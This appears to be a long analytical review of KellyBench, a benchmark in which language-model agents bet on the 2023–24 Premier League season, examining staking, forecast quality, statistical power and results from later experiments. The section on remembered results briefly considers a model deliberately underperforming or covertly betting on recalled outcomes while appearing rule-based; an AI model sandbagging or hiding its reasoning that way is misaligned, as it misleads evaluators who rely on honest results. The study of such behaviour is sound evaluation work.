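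KellyBench offers five bets on each of 380 matches, or 1,900 in all, and the quant took about 2% of them. With only a few well-tested features, the quant's model presumably produced probabilities that rarely differed from those implied by the odds by enough to cover the margin. Being this selective limits how often the bettor pays the margin. At 2% stakes, a bettor with no edge would lose 3.8% of the bankroll over 39 bets and 22.2% over 249. If the edge is real, though, making fewer bets means a smaller profit. The quant said that more time would have allowed more features based on individual players, and so more bets.

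(Thirty-nine bets can't satisfy the rule of one bet per matchday over 120 matchdays. Either the count leaves out penny bets, which would have cost at most £1.19 over the season, or the rule did not apply to the quant.)

### How much the 5.1% profit shows

According to the quant's model, the 39 bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall. For equal bets at odds of 2.10, that corresponds to an edge of about 5% of the stake. Reducing the chance of a loss to 5% would take about 1,130 such bets, or 29 seasons at the quant's rate.

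A bettor with no edge who placed the same 39 bets would make a profit about 39% of the time, compared with 62% for a bettor with the edge that the quant claimed. A profitable season is only about 1.6 times as likely with the edge as without it, so a profit is weak evidence that the quant had an edge. *A view from the Pinnacle*, a betting newsletter post, warns that even nearly 7,000 bets may not be enough to separate skill from luck at an expected return of 4.2%. That many would usually be enough at odds of 2.10. At odds of 5.00, results vary about twice as much, and a 4.2% return over that many bets would be less than two standard errors above zero.

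Hindsight may also have helped the two people. Grady and colleagues took precautions against agents remembering the season, but the people could have remembered it too, and someone who models football for a living probably knew roughly how it went. The quant also doesn't say which seasons the final backtest covered. If it included 2023–24, the quant chose the features partly for how well they worked on the same matches that produced the 5.1%.

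The quant took precautions that the agents mostly skipped. Those precautions would have been sensible even if the 39 bets had lost money, so the quant's method is better evidence than the profit.

### Dixon–Coles and the favourites rule

Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, fitted their model to English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995 and tested it against bookmakers' odds from 1995–96. The model gives each team one number for its attack and one for its defence. Each side's expected goals depend on its own attack and its opponent's defence, and the home side gets a bonus. The Poisson distribution then turns the expected goals into a probability for every score, which is enough to price all five KellyBench bets.

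Dixon and Coles refined this older approach in two ways. First, they gave recent matches more weight when estimating the teams' strengths. If the weight halves every year, a match from two years ago counts a quarter as much as one played today. Second, they corrected the chances of the four lowest scores, because the two teams' goals are not quite independent. The model multiplies the chance of 0–0 by 1 − λμρ, of 1–0 by 1 + μρ, of 0–1 by 1 + λρ and of 1–1 by 1 − ρ, where λ and μ are the home and away sides' expected goals and ρ sets the strength of the correction. If the sides expect 1.4 and 1.2 goals and ρ is −0.1, the chance of a draw rises from 26.2% to 28.7%.

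That correction was a poor fit for the 2023–24 season. Draws were unusually rare, and matches averaged 3.28 goals instead of the usual 2.67. If every match had the same expected number of goals, the chance of fewer than three would be 50% at the historical rate and 36% at that season's rate. A model that adjusted slowly would show false edges on draws and on under 2.5 goals. This may explain part of the 15.4% loss, though at 2% stakes the bookmaker's margin alone could account for all of it.

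Grady and colleagues consider the model outdated because newer methods let a team's strength change over time and track how uncertain the estimate is. It still finished far ahead of GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. But without knowing its stakes, nobody can tell how much of that gap came from better forecasts and how much from smaller bets.

The favourites rule needs no forecast. It makes money only if bookmakers underrate favourites by more than their margin. Grady and colleagues plot its bankroll but don't give its return. A bettor who used it on all 380 matches at odds of about 1.70 would typically finish with about £60 of the original £220 if the market's probabilities were right. It may have done better than that in a season with few draws.

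### The experts' checklist

One profitable or unprofitable season says little about how good a strategy was, so Grady and colleagues also graded the strategies themselves. They asked people who had worked at leading quantitative betting funds to help write a checklist of 45 criteria, worth 52 points in total. A strategy's share of those points is its sophistication score. They have published only four of the criteria, to keep the rest from becoming a recipe for future models:

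| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Kelly staking | 0 for none, 1 for full Kelly, 2 for fractional Kelly |
| Team strengths that change over time | 0 for none, 1 for an exponential average or Elo ratings, 2 for a state-space model |
| A special approach for promoted teams | 0 or 1 |
| A correction for false positives, such as Bonferroni | 0 or 1 |

A state-space model is one of the newer methods that track a team's changing strength and the uncertainty around it. Dixon–Coles gives recent matches more weight, so it would presumably earn one point on that line.

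The human quant scored 38 points (73.1%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the models at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 22.3%, GLM-5 at 17.3%, Kimi K2.5 at 12.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 8.8%. Grady and colleagues take these scores as evidence against the objection that the agents were doing their best with poor data. For example, the agents almost never used the detailed player statistics, relying instead on simpler team statistics.

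The checklist measures whether a strategy includes a technique, not whether the technique worked. Opus's quarter-Kelly bet on Burnley would earn full marks for staking, even though the right stake was probably nothing. GPT-5.4's fixed percentages earn no marks for staking, but GPT-5.4 had the best average return. The quant's high score would also mean less if the quant had seen the checklist beforehand, and Grady and colleagues don't say whether that happened. Runs with higher scores went bankrupt less often, but some of the points are for staking, which directly affects the risk of bankruptcy.

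### Opus 4.6 with papers, another harness and the checklist

Opus may have lost money because it lacked specialist knowledge. It had no internet access, so it could not look up how professionals forecast football. Grady and colleagues tested this explanation by adding to its files a research report and more than 30 academic papers on subjects including goal models, expected goals and Kelly betting. In a second trial, they kept the papers and also switched the harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. A harness is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and manages the model's history. They ran each trial three times.

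In both trials, the average final bankroll was lower than in the standard runs. With the papers, Opus's sophistication score was 29.5%, the same as in the three standard runs that Grady and colleagues used for comparison. Opus read the research report but did not read all the papers thoroughly. Its main change was to use Dixon–Coles models more often, which Grady and colleagues suggest may show poor "taste" in judging which research matters.

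In a third trial, which had three runs, Opus received the checklist itself. Its sophistication score rose to 55.0% and its average return to −0.7%, although it still didn't follow all the instructions.

Opus scored higher partly because it was working from the list that Grady and colleagues used to mark it, but the result does show that it could carry out many of the techniques once they were listed. The papers must have described some of the same techniques, but Opus would have had to pick out the useful ones and turn them into steps. Its main problem in the standard runs may therefore have been choosing which knowledge to use, rather than lacking it. For example, Opus repeatedly noticed that its edges on promoted teams looked false and bet anyway, whereas the checklist explicitly includes a special approach to those clubs.

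But even with the list, Opus skipped instructions it had been given, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the whole problem.

The improved return is harder to interpret because Grady and colleagues don't report how many bets Opus placed in these runs or how accurate its forecasts were. A bettor whose forecasts were good enough to nearly cover the bookmaker's margin might lose about 0.7%, but so might one who hardly bet at all. If the checklist mainly made Opus more cautious, it improved how Opus handled risk without giving it an edge.

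Luck could also account for the whole difference. Opus's five standard runs ranged from −44.7% to +21.5%, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. The gap of 10.5 points between −11.2% and −0.7% is about 0.6 standard errors when one average comes from five runs and the other from three. Of the ten ways to pick three of the five standard runs, two give an average better than −0.7% without the checklist. Reliably detecting a real improvement of 10.5 points would take about 85 runs of each kind, which would cost about $340,000 at roughly $2,000 per run. Three runs are also too few to show whether the papers or Claude Code helped or hurt a little.

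## What separated the surviving runs from the failed ones

Nineteen of the 25 runs finished with money left, though one of them had only £25. By final bankroll, the runs fall into three groups:

| Final bankroll | Runs | Models | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the £220 | 13 | GPT-5.4 (5), Claude Opus 4.6 (5), GLM-5 (2), Gemini 3.1 Pro (1) | −8% |
| Less than half, but not zero | 6 | Kimi K2.5 (3), GLM-5 (2), Gemini 3.1 Pro (1) | −71% |
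| Zero | 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (3), Kimi K2.5 (2), GLM-5 (1) | −100% |

The six bankruptcies account for just over half of the total net loss. Of the other 19 runs, 16 lost money, and the average loss across all 19 was 28%.

GPT-5.4 and Opus had the smallest log-loss gap to the market (+0.016, compared with +0.080 for Kimi K2.5). They also staked more carefully and adapted more during the season. Because the same models had all these strengths, comparing models can't show which strength kept their runs from failing. Grady and colleagues call weak forecasts the "fundamental driver" of the losses and say poor risk management often made the losses worse.

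### The same bets at three stakes

Suppose a bettor places 200 bets at odds of 1.90, each with an even chance of winning. Uhrín and colleagues use the same bet, as a coin toss, to illustrate a game in which no strategy makes a long-run profit. Each £1 staked returns 95p on average. Starting from £220, the results depend on the stake as follows:

| Stake, as a share of the current bankroll | Typical final bankroll | Share of the start | Chance of a profit |
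|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £197 | 90% | 22% |
| 5% | £106 | 48% | 14% |
| 8% | £55 | 25% | 9% |

The bets are identical in all three rows. At 1%, the bettor stakes about twice the starting bankroll over the season and loses 5% of that to the bookmaker's margin. At 8%, the bettor stakes more and so loses more to the margin, and the larger swings shrink the bankroll further. A win followed by a loss at 8% multiplies the bankroll by 1.072 and then by 0.92, which leaves 98.6% of it, compared with 99.9% at 1%.

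Grady and colleagues are partly right, because no stake in this example makes a profit likely. But the typical loss can be a tenth of the bankroll or three quarters of it, depending on the stake. Ruin depends even more on staking, because betting a fixed percentage below 100% never reduces the bankroll to exactly zero.

Three of the 25 runs (12%) were profitable, which is within the range shown in the last column for bettors with no edge.

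### Swapping forecasts and stakes

The next example compares two bettors who use the Kelly criterion, one with the best log-loss gap and one with the worst. Both make the same 200 bets at odds of 1.90, again with a true 50% chance of winning each bet. The best gap, +0.016, corresponds to estimating that chance at 59%, and the worst, +0.080, corresponds to estimating it at 69%. The table shows each bettor's typical final bankroll.

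| Log-loss gap | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Quarter Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.016 (GPT-5.4 and Opus) | £12 | £77 | £143 |
| +0.080 (Kimi K2.5) | Less than 1p | £2 | £45 |

With quarter Kelly, the bettor with the worst forecasts keeps almost four times as much as the bettor with the best forecasts keeps with full Kelly. This fits a more general conclusion by Uhrín and colleagues, who say that a worse model with a better staking strategy can easily outperform a better model with a worse one. (They also count a bankroll as ruined once it falls below 0.01% of its starting value. That would be about 2p in KellyBench, where such a run would still count as a survivor.)

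The difference between the two rows comes entirely from the stakes. Both bettors make the same bets with the same chance of winning, but under full Kelly the first stakes 13% of the bankroll and the second stakes 35%. If both staked a fixed 5%, each would typically finish with £106. A Kelly bettor's stakes depend on their forecasts, so bad forecasts lead to bad stakes.

Forecasts also determine which bets an agent places, which this example leaves out. With a better model, the agent might have found bets with a real edge or declined some of the bad ones.

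### A worse log loss can hide a real edge

The log-loss gap is weaker evidence for the claim about forecasts than it appears, because a less accurate model can still find profitable bets. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* explains that this is possible because a bettor can choose which prices to accept, while a bookmaker has to quote one on every match.

Grady and colleagues measured the gap only on placed bets, but even on those bets, a worse log loss than the market's doesn't rule out an edge. Suppose a bettor estimates a 65% chance of winning, the market estimates 50%, and the true chance is 55%. The bettor's log loss is 0.016 worse than the market's, the same gap as for GPT-5.4 and Opus. Yet at odds of 1.90, each bet has a real edge of 4.5%.

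That bettor could make or lose money on the same 200 bets, depending on the size of the stakes. Staking 5% of the bankroll on each bet typically turns £220 into £276. Staking 26%, the full Kelly stake for the 65% estimate, typically leaves £4.

A bettor with a gap of +0.016 could therefore have no edge and should stop betting, or could be overestimating a real edge and should stake less. The average profit per £1 staked would help distinguish these cases. Grady and colleagues don't report this, but they do report a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. GPT-5.4's ratio, calculated from individual bets, is −0.35, so its bets lost money on average.

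False edges also seem the likelier explanation for the other models. Overestimating a real edge would not explain a 40% chance for Burnley against the reigning champions, or a 233% edge on the team at the bottom of the league. Forecasts this poor probably made most of the agents' bets losing ones, but the size of the losses depended heavily on how much the agents staked.

### Failure counts across the 25 runs

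Grady and colleagues counted how often each kind of failure occurred. A run can appear in several rows.

| Failure | Runs affected |
|---|---|
| No general method for promoted teams | 22 |
| Poorly calibrated probabilities for draws or longshots | 22 |
| Did not call the betting tools correctly at some point | 13 |
| No Kelly or other principled staking when betting | 9 |
| Declared the season over too early | 8 |
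| Wrote Kelly code but never used it when betting | 7 |
| Never retrained the forecasting model | 7 |
| Leaked results into the backtest or the predictions | 7 |
| Went bankrupt | 6 |

The two most common failures can help explain why so many runs lost money, but they explain little about why some survived, because only three runs avoided each one. For either failure, even if all three runs that avoided it survived, the other 16 survivors had the same failure as the bankrupt runs.

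Staking failures were rarer and led more directly to ruin. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion in its reasoning, so ignorance of it wasn't the cause. Seven runs had Kelly code but didn't use it, and at least two of them went bankrupt: Gemini's run with flat £10 bets and Kimi's run with the accidental £251 bet. GPT-5.4 and Opus set their stakes by rule instead of ad hoc, and none of their ten runs went broke. But GLM-5's bankrupt run used quarter Kelly, so a principled rule didn't guarantee survival.

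Grady and colleagues report six bankruptcies in total, but not how many were among the nine runs without principled staking. They also don't say whether GPT-5.4's fixed percentages count as principled. The percentages probably do, since they praise GPT-5.4 for "systematic staking rules". If the percentages don't count, GPT-5.4's five runs are among the nine, and at most four of the six bankruptcies can be in that group.

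### Promoted teams

The 22 runs without a general method for promoted teams had no single rule that covered Burnley, Luton Town and Sheffield United. Grady and colleagues don't identify the three runs that had one, and they write elsewhere that no model found a general solution. The three may be runs like GPT-5.4's, which in effect relied on the odds for its forecasts of unfamiliar clubs.

An agent could have built a general method for rating promoted clubs from the data it had. The match records go back to 1993–94 and include more than 80 clubs in their first season after promotion. It could have used those records to estimate how a promoted club usually performs, started all three new clubs at that level, and given their own results more weight as the season progressed. This method would not have needed any earlier Premier League matches for Luton.

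The player data also covers the second division, but those statistics are harder to use. Grady and colleagues note that second-division clubs play Premier League clubs only occasionally, in cup matches, so the two levels can rarely be compared directly. Promoted clubs also tend to change their squads before the new season. A promoted club's good statistics may therefore reflect weaker opponents and players who have since left.

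Under Kelly staking, an agent that overrates a promoted club also bets too much on it. Smaller stakes on these clubs would have reduced the losses even without better forecasts.

### Retraining and changing strategy

Grady and colleagues distinguish two ways of adapting during the season. An agent can retrain its forecasting model on new results, or change its strategy after poor results, for example by replacing the model or reducing its stakes. They found the agents weak at both, especially at changing strategy, which only the strongest models did.

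Grady and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how common retraining was. They write that most runs fitted a model once and never updated it, but their table lists only seven such runs. Their descriptions of individual runs support the first account. Four Gemini runs never retrained, and Kimi's adaptation is rated "None", which adds five more runs for a total of nine. The same descriptions mention retraining or a similar update in only seven runs: three by GPT-5.4, two by Opus, and one each by GLM-5 and Gemini. The table's figure may be a mistaken count of these seven, or it may be based on a narrower definition of "never retrained".

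When Grady and colleagues grouped the runs by how much they adapted, the differences were large:

| Group | Average return |
|---|---|
| Fully adaptive | −11.1% |
| Partly adaptive | −49.6% |
| Static | −70.0% |

The paper doesn't give the sizes of the groups, but if each of the 25 runs is in exactly one group, only sizes of 6, 13 and 6 are consistent with the overall average return of −45.3%. Gemini's four runs without retraining, Kimi's run that lost 77.7%, and Opus's profitable run together give the static group's average. Other sets of six fit too, but the paper describes each of these runs as either unretrained or running on autopilot. If these six are the static group, Gemini's bankruptcies make up half of it, and the Opus run's return was 110 percentage points higher than the average of the other five.

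Grady and colleagues rate GPT-5.4's adaptation as full, Opus's and GLM-5's as partial, Gemini's as minimal and Kimi's as none. The models' average returns fall in the same order. This doesn't show that adapting caused the better returns, because the stronger models, which adapted more, also had better forecasts and safer stakes.

Comparing runs by the same model removes some of this problem, and the results are mixed. Gemini did best in the only run where it retrained. Opus never adapted in its best run, and GPT-5.4 did worst when it kept switching between four betting rules. GLM-5 lost twice as much in the run where it retrained on every matchday as it did in its best run.

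The timing of losses can also distort the comparison in either direction. A run that goes bankrupt early has less time to adapt, which makes static runs look worse. But agents often change strategy because they have already lost money, which makes adaptive runs look worse.

Retraining may have a smaller effect than it seems. Opus's first model used ten seasons of data, or about 3,800 matches. Halfway through the new season, only 190 more have been played, an increase of 5%. If every match has the same weight, refitting the model will hardly change it. New results matter more if the model gives extra weight to recent matches or its inputs describe a team's current form. An agent can also update those inputs without retraining, for example by recalculating Elo ratings after every match while the rest of the model stays fixed.

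Grady and colleagues suggest that the market's information advantage grew over the season if agents did not retrain. If so, the log-loss gap should have widened from August to May in the static runs, and widened less or not at all in the other runs. They report only a season-wide average, so this explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly.

Changing strategy can limit losses even if forecasts don't improve. A bettor with no edge who stakes 5% on each of 200 bets at odds of 1.90 typically ends with £106. Cutting the stake to 1% after 100 bets raises that to £145, and cutting it to a penny raises it to about £153. Switching to another model with no edge while still staking 5% leaves the result at £106. Reducing stakes is therefore the most dependable change to make after losses. Replacing the model helps only if the new one is better, which a few months of betting results can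 rarely establish.

### Checklist scores and ruin

Grady and colleagues report that about 55% of runs that scored 0 to 5 of the 52 points on the experts' checklist ended in ruin, compared with about 8% of those that scored 11 to 18. If these figures cover only the 25 main runs, that is probably five bankruptcies in nine runs for the low-scoring group and one in 12 or 13 for the higher-scoring group.

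Part of this link is probably built in, as Grady and colleagues acknowledge, because fractional Kelly earns two points and also makes ruin less likely. The two groups are at least six points apart, so those two points can't explain the whole link, but some of the unpublished criteria may also cover staking.

The mix of models also differs between the groups. Gemini averaged 4.6 points and had three bankruptcies. GPT-5.4 and Opus averaged 11.6 and 13.8 points and had none, so their runs probably make up much of the higher-scoring group. Any other advantage these two models had could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the higher score.

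The scores correlate more closely with ruin than with returns. Kimi scored higher than Gemini but lost more on average, and Opus scored higher than GPT-5.4 but lost slightly more. A fairer test of the checklist would leave out the staking criteria and check whether, among runs by the same model, those that scored higher on the remaining criteria made more accurate forecasts.

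## How much one season and five runs per model can show

In all 25 runs in KellyBench's main results, the agents bet on the same 380 matches. When Manchester City won at Burnley, every agent that had backed Burnley lost its stake. Five runs per model therefore show how much a model's results vary between attempts at the same season, but not how much they would vary between seasons.

Suppose a model's return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across seasons, and another 20 across runs of the same season. The average of five runs on one season then has a standard error of 22 points. A hundred runs on that season would only lower it to 20, while one run on each of five seasons would lower it to 13.

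Grady and colleagues accept that they would need more seasons to rank the models firmly, but argue that one season already exposes many failures, that no model made a consistent profit, and that runs are expensive. Their argument is convincing about the failures, since staking 98% of a bankroll by accident is a mistake in any season, but it is a much weaker defence of the ranking.

KellyBench also contains the 2000–01, 2010–11 and 2020–21 seasons, which General Reasoning set aside for training agents. Running the five models on them would have given a rough check on how much the results depended on the 2023–24 season. These seasons are imperfect substitutes because the historical odds supplied to agents start only in 2002–03 and clubs played most of 2020–21 without crowds.

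### Which models the tests can tell apart

Grady and colleagues pooled each model's daily log returns from all five runs and compared every pair of models with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the two models' returns together and checks whether one model's tend to rank higher. The table gives the p-values, the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models' returns followed the same pattern. They adjusted the p-values for making ten comparisons.

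| | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.209 | 0.010 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | | 0.057 | <0.001 | 0.002 |
| GLM-5 | | | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | | | 0.736 |

By the usual 0.05 standard, GPT-5.4 and Opus both differ from Gemini and Kimi, but not from each other. GLM-5 differs only from Opus.

Even these results may be less certain than they appear. Five runs of 120 matchdays give up to 600 returns per model, and the test assumes they are independent. If the returns of any two runs by the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the 600 would carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. Grady and colleagues give the same warning. On the other hand, the test ignores the luck that two models share on a given day, which a day-by-day comparison would cancel out.

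Ranks also don't measure profit. An agent that backs one outsider a day at odds of 10.00, with a true 12% chance of winning, has an edge but loses on 88% of days. An agent placing penny bets would rank above it on those days. The significant differences could therefore partly reflect how the models bet rather than how much they made.

The average returns of GPT-5.4 and Opus are 3.3 points apart, about a fifth of the standard error of that difference. Reliably detecting a real gap of this size would take roughly 870 runs of each model. At $2,000 a run, that would cost about $3.5 million, and it would still show only which model does better on the 2023–24 season.

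### Why April's press reports put Opus first

In April 2026, the Argentine business newspaper El Cronista correctly reported that Opus did best, with an average loss of 11%. The first release had three runs per model. Grady and colleagues later added two more for each of the five models they kept, and Opus no longer ranks first.

| | First release | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main results | 8 | 5 |
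| Runs per model | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average return | about −11% | −11.2% |
| GPT-5.4, average return | −13.6% | −7.9% |

The two sets of averages imply that GPT-5.4's two new runs were its best and its worst. Its five returns add up to about −39.7 points and its first three to about −40.8, so the two new ones add up to about +1.1. The best run, at +34.1%, can't have been among the first three, because the other two would then have had to average about −37%, and no GPT-5.4 run lost more than 32.9%. The other new run must therefore have lost about 33%, which matches the worst run.

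Opus shows the same pattern. The only three of its five runs that fit both the −11% average and the reported best result near breakeven are those that returned −0.3%, −13.8% and about −19%. Its new runs were therefore the +21.5% and the −44.7%. For any one model, the last two of five runs have a one in ten chance of being the best and the worst. This may have happened to both models by coincidence, or the later runs may have differed in some way that Grady and colleagues don't describe.

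The April figures made Opus look much steadier than it was. Its first three returns had a standard deviation of about 10 points, compared with 24 for all five. GPT-5.4 overtook Opus only because of one run, which depended on a single winning bet at odds of 10.0.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results changed too. El Cronista reported that one of its three attempts made a 34% profit and another went bankrupt. If that was the only bankruptcy, the third attempt was the run that returned −63.6%, the average return was about −43%, and both new runs went bankrupt.

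The five-run figures are better to quote because they include the original runs. But the change of leader is a good reason not to give much weight to which model ranks first.

### Reshuffling Opus 4.6's season

Grady and colleagues also estimated how often Opus might make a profit. They simulated 50,000 seasons using a hierarchical bootstrap. For each season, they picked one of Opus's five runs at random, then drew a daily return from that run for every matchday. About 33% of the simulated seasons were profitable.

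This is not Opus's chance of making a profit in a new season, because all 50,000 simulated seasons consist of days from 2023–24 in a different order and so have that season's many goals and few draws. The simulation also scrambles the order of events in each run, so if Opus reduced its stakes after a losing streak, a simulated season can put the smaller stakes before the streak.

A profit in a third of seasons doesn't require an edge either. A bettor with no edge who places 202 bets, Opus's average, at odds of 5.00 with 1% stakes will make a profit about 28% of the time. Grady and colleagues conclude that Opus can make money over a season but doesn't consistently beat the market.

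### Was there an edge to find?

Perhaps the agents lost because the odds were too accurate to beat. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that the Premier League is widely considered one of the most efficient betting markets in the world, meaning its odds already reflect nearly all public information. They cite *Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market* (2020), for which Elaad, Reade and Singleton collected 51 bookmakers' final odds on more than 16,000 English matches from 2010 to 2018. Of these matches, 3,039 were in the Premier League, where the bookmakers' margin averaged 4.8%.

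Elaad and colleagues tested whether Premier League odds were biased for or against home wins, away wins, draws, favourites or longshots. For each possible result, they took 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and subtracted the probability implied by the odds. In an efficient market, nothing known before the match should predict these errors, apart from the bookmaker's margin. The researchers found no significant bias (p = 0.70).

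They did find that most individual bookmakers failed to make full use of their competitors' odds, but the unused information explained at most 0.1% of the variation in any bookmaker's errors. A KellyBench agent would struggle to exploit even that, because it sees only one price for each result, normally from Bet365, while a real bettor can compare bookmakers and take the best price.

This is good evidence against simple rules such as always backing the favourite. It doesn't settle whether a detailed model of teams and players could find an edge, because Elaad and colleagues didn't test one. Grady and colleagues argue that it could, because an agent's own model doesn't need to include all the information in the odds if the agent blends the two, as Benter did.

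That works only if the model knows something the odds don't. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, tested this on 19 seasons of Serie A, the top Italian division. Pitcan combined a Dixon–Coles model with the closing odds, after removing the margin, using

blended probability ∝ (market probability)^(1 − w) × (model probability)^w,

and looked for the weight w, between 0 and 1, that gave the lowest log loss. The best weight was zero. Any weight on the model made the forecasts worse, both in the seasons used to choose w and in seven later seasons.

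Pitcan then fitted the same kind of model to shots on target, in case goals were too rare to show how good a team was. The new model contained extra information, since it got a weight of 0.35 when blended with the goals model. But when blended with the odds it got a weight of zero, as the goals model had, so the odds already reflected that information.

On home wins, Pitcan's model was better calibrated than the market, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often home teams won. It still forecast worse overall because it was worse at separating likely home wins from unlikely ones. An agent that checked only its model's calibration could easily decide it was ready to bet when it wasn't.

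Pitcan's result weakens Grady and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it. Both models used only team-level data, whereas KellyBench supplies detailed player statistics that the agents mostly ignored. For most seasons, Pitcan also used closing odds from Pinnacle, a low-margin bookmaker whose prices are among the most accurate. And a single weight for all matches could hide an edge on a few of them. The human quant's profit on 39 bets could come from a few small edges, but it could also be luck.

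### What the margin does to the ranking

Grady and colleagues also defend their choice of odds by noting that the models' returns were typically below −10%. This argument is weak when applied to the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Opus, because an agent pays the bookmaker's margin on every bet. A bettor with no edge who places 115 bets, each 4% of the bankroll, loses about 21% on average, which is more than either model lost.

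Without the margin, winning bets would have paid about 5% more. Over 115 bets of 4% of the bankroll at odds of 2.10, that would raise the final bankroll by roughly a quarter, enough to turn GPT-5.4's average loss of 7.9% into a profit of about 16%. So the finding that every model lost money depends partly on the odds that Grady and colleagues chose. The heavier losses would remain without the margin. Kimi K2.5 finished with about 10% of its bankroll on average, and a quarter more than that is only 13%.

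If there was little or no edge to find, the returns measure restraint more than forecasting skill, and a worse forecaster can rank higher by betting less. Suppose one agent forecasts well enough to cut its average loss to 2% of each stake, and places 300 bets of 5% of its current bankroll. It will finish about 26% down on average. A second agent with no forecasting skill loses an average of 5% of each stake, but it places only 100 bets of 1% and finishes about 5% down.

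That is a fair result for a test of risk management, and the compulsory bet hardly interferes, since it can be as small as a penny. But a ranking by returns should not also be used as a ranking of forecasting ability. Log loss on every match would be a better measure of forecasting ability.

### Remembered results

The training data for all five models included text written after the 2023–24 season ended. GPT-5.4 recalled the result of Burnley v Manchester City and noted that the score supported bets on an away win and over 2.5 goals, but it relied on its forecasting model instead.

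Grady and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that memory didn't drive the bets. Agents appeared to follow the instruction to use a rules-based strategy. An agent that was secretly picking known winners would have to keep adjusting its rules to justify them, and most agents hardly changed their rules. The agents also lost money. Grady and colleagues can't rule out that a model did badly on purpose, but they consider it unlikely.

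The low returns strongly suggest that the agents weren't betting on remembered results. An agent that remembered one winner per matchday, at odds of only 1.33, and staked 10% of its bankroll on it would turn £220 into about £10,800, while the best run finished with £295.

Occasional use of memory would be much harder to spot. GPT-5.4 seems not to have used memory for its win at odds of 10.0, the obvious bet to suspect because the result was unlikely and made a large difference. The win came after ten straight losses, and the £8.64 stake was small for an agent that knew it would win.

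An agent could also have used general knowledge of the season. Football models often adjust the chance of a draw upward. Grady and colleagues describe how an agent that knew 2023–24 was unusually high-scoring could quietly leave out this adjustment and so find reasons to bet against draws. GLM-5 and Opus instead overrated draws.

Remembering the results should have helped the models, so memory is a weak objection to the finding that they lost money. It matters more for comparing models, because one may have remembered more than another. Testing models on matches that haven't been played yet avoids the problem. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected forecasts for 104 matches two hours before kick-off, and no model's advantage over the closing odds remained significant after statistical correction.

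### Results since April

A news aggregator's copy of a June 2026 post by General Reasoning gives returns for four newer models: about −30% for GLM 5.2, about −60% for Kimi K2.6, and −78% and −99% for two models from the French company Mistral. These figures are less certain than the April ones because they are second-hand and lack the detail of the original paper.

Both updated models did better than their predecessors, though neither came close to breaking even. GLM improved by about 22 points, but GLM-5's five runs varied widely. Assuming five runs for each model and a similar spread, that improvement is only about one standard error. Kimi's gain of about 30 points is harder to attribute to luck, because all five Kimi K2.5 runs lost between 78% and 100%.

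General Reasoning does not appear to have published scores for models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since April. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were several generations old by December 2026, so their results are not a guide to what the latest models would do with the same £220.

Memorization would also be a more serious concern if newer models were tested on the same season, because their training data may include the KellyBench paper, which mentions the Burnley score and the winning bet on Arsenal v Aston Villa. A profit would then be harder to interpret than the April losses were. Grady and colleagues plan to move to live matches once models start to do well or show signs of exploiting what they remember.

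## How language models size bets in other experiments

KellyBench tested five models on one football season, so its staking failures might be specific to that test. Some of the same failures appear in other experiments where language models choose their stakes. But most of these experiments limit how much a model can lose, and the one in which models often went broke used a game where players lose money on average.

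### Four models at the 2026 World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament before they were played, so the results could not be in the models' training data. About a day before each match, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for the three possible results, and could stake up to $100 of virtual money on one of them. The bookmakers' margin averaged about 5%, close to that in KellyBench.

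The models picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, but their returns differed greatly. The returns below are profits per dollar staked, whereas KellyBench reports changes in bankroll.

| Model | Bets | Average stake | Correlation of stake with confidence | Bets against the market's favourite | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | $61 | 0.85 | 5% | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | 0.53 | 36% | +8.0% |
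| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | 0.54 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −0.20 | 58% | −18.1% |

Claude lost money through its choice of bets rather than through poor forecasts. Its log loss over all 104 matches was 0.806, and the market's was 0.807. It mentioned the odds in every forecast, yet more than half its bets went against the favourite, and it tended to stake more on the less likely results. Opus 4.6 did something similar in KellyBench when it backed Burnley against Manchester City. When a model forecasts about as well as the market, it is often wrong about the matches on which they disagree most.

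Claude was probably also unlucky. Favourites in this tournament won more often than their odds implied. Those with a market probability of about 62% won 78% of the time. If each model had staked a constant amount per bet, the gap between Grok's return and Claude's would be about 1.8 standard errors, so luck could explain much of it.

Betting a flat $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any of the models earned. But it would have required staking far more money, $10,400 in total, so the return would have been 10.0%, about the same as Grok's.

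Ding and colleagues describe Grok's staking as "Kelly-like" because its stakes rose with its confidence. But a Kelly stake depends on the edge and the odds. A Kelly bettor stakes nothing on a team with an 80% chance of winning at odds of 1.25, because the odds also imply 80%, but stakes 6.7% of the bankroll on an outsider with a 30% chance at odds of 4.00. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with its claimed edge. It also bet on every match, while ChatGPT skipped 49 and Claude skipped 31. Grok's probabilities followed the market's closely, so a Kelly bettor using them would presumably have skipped many matches.

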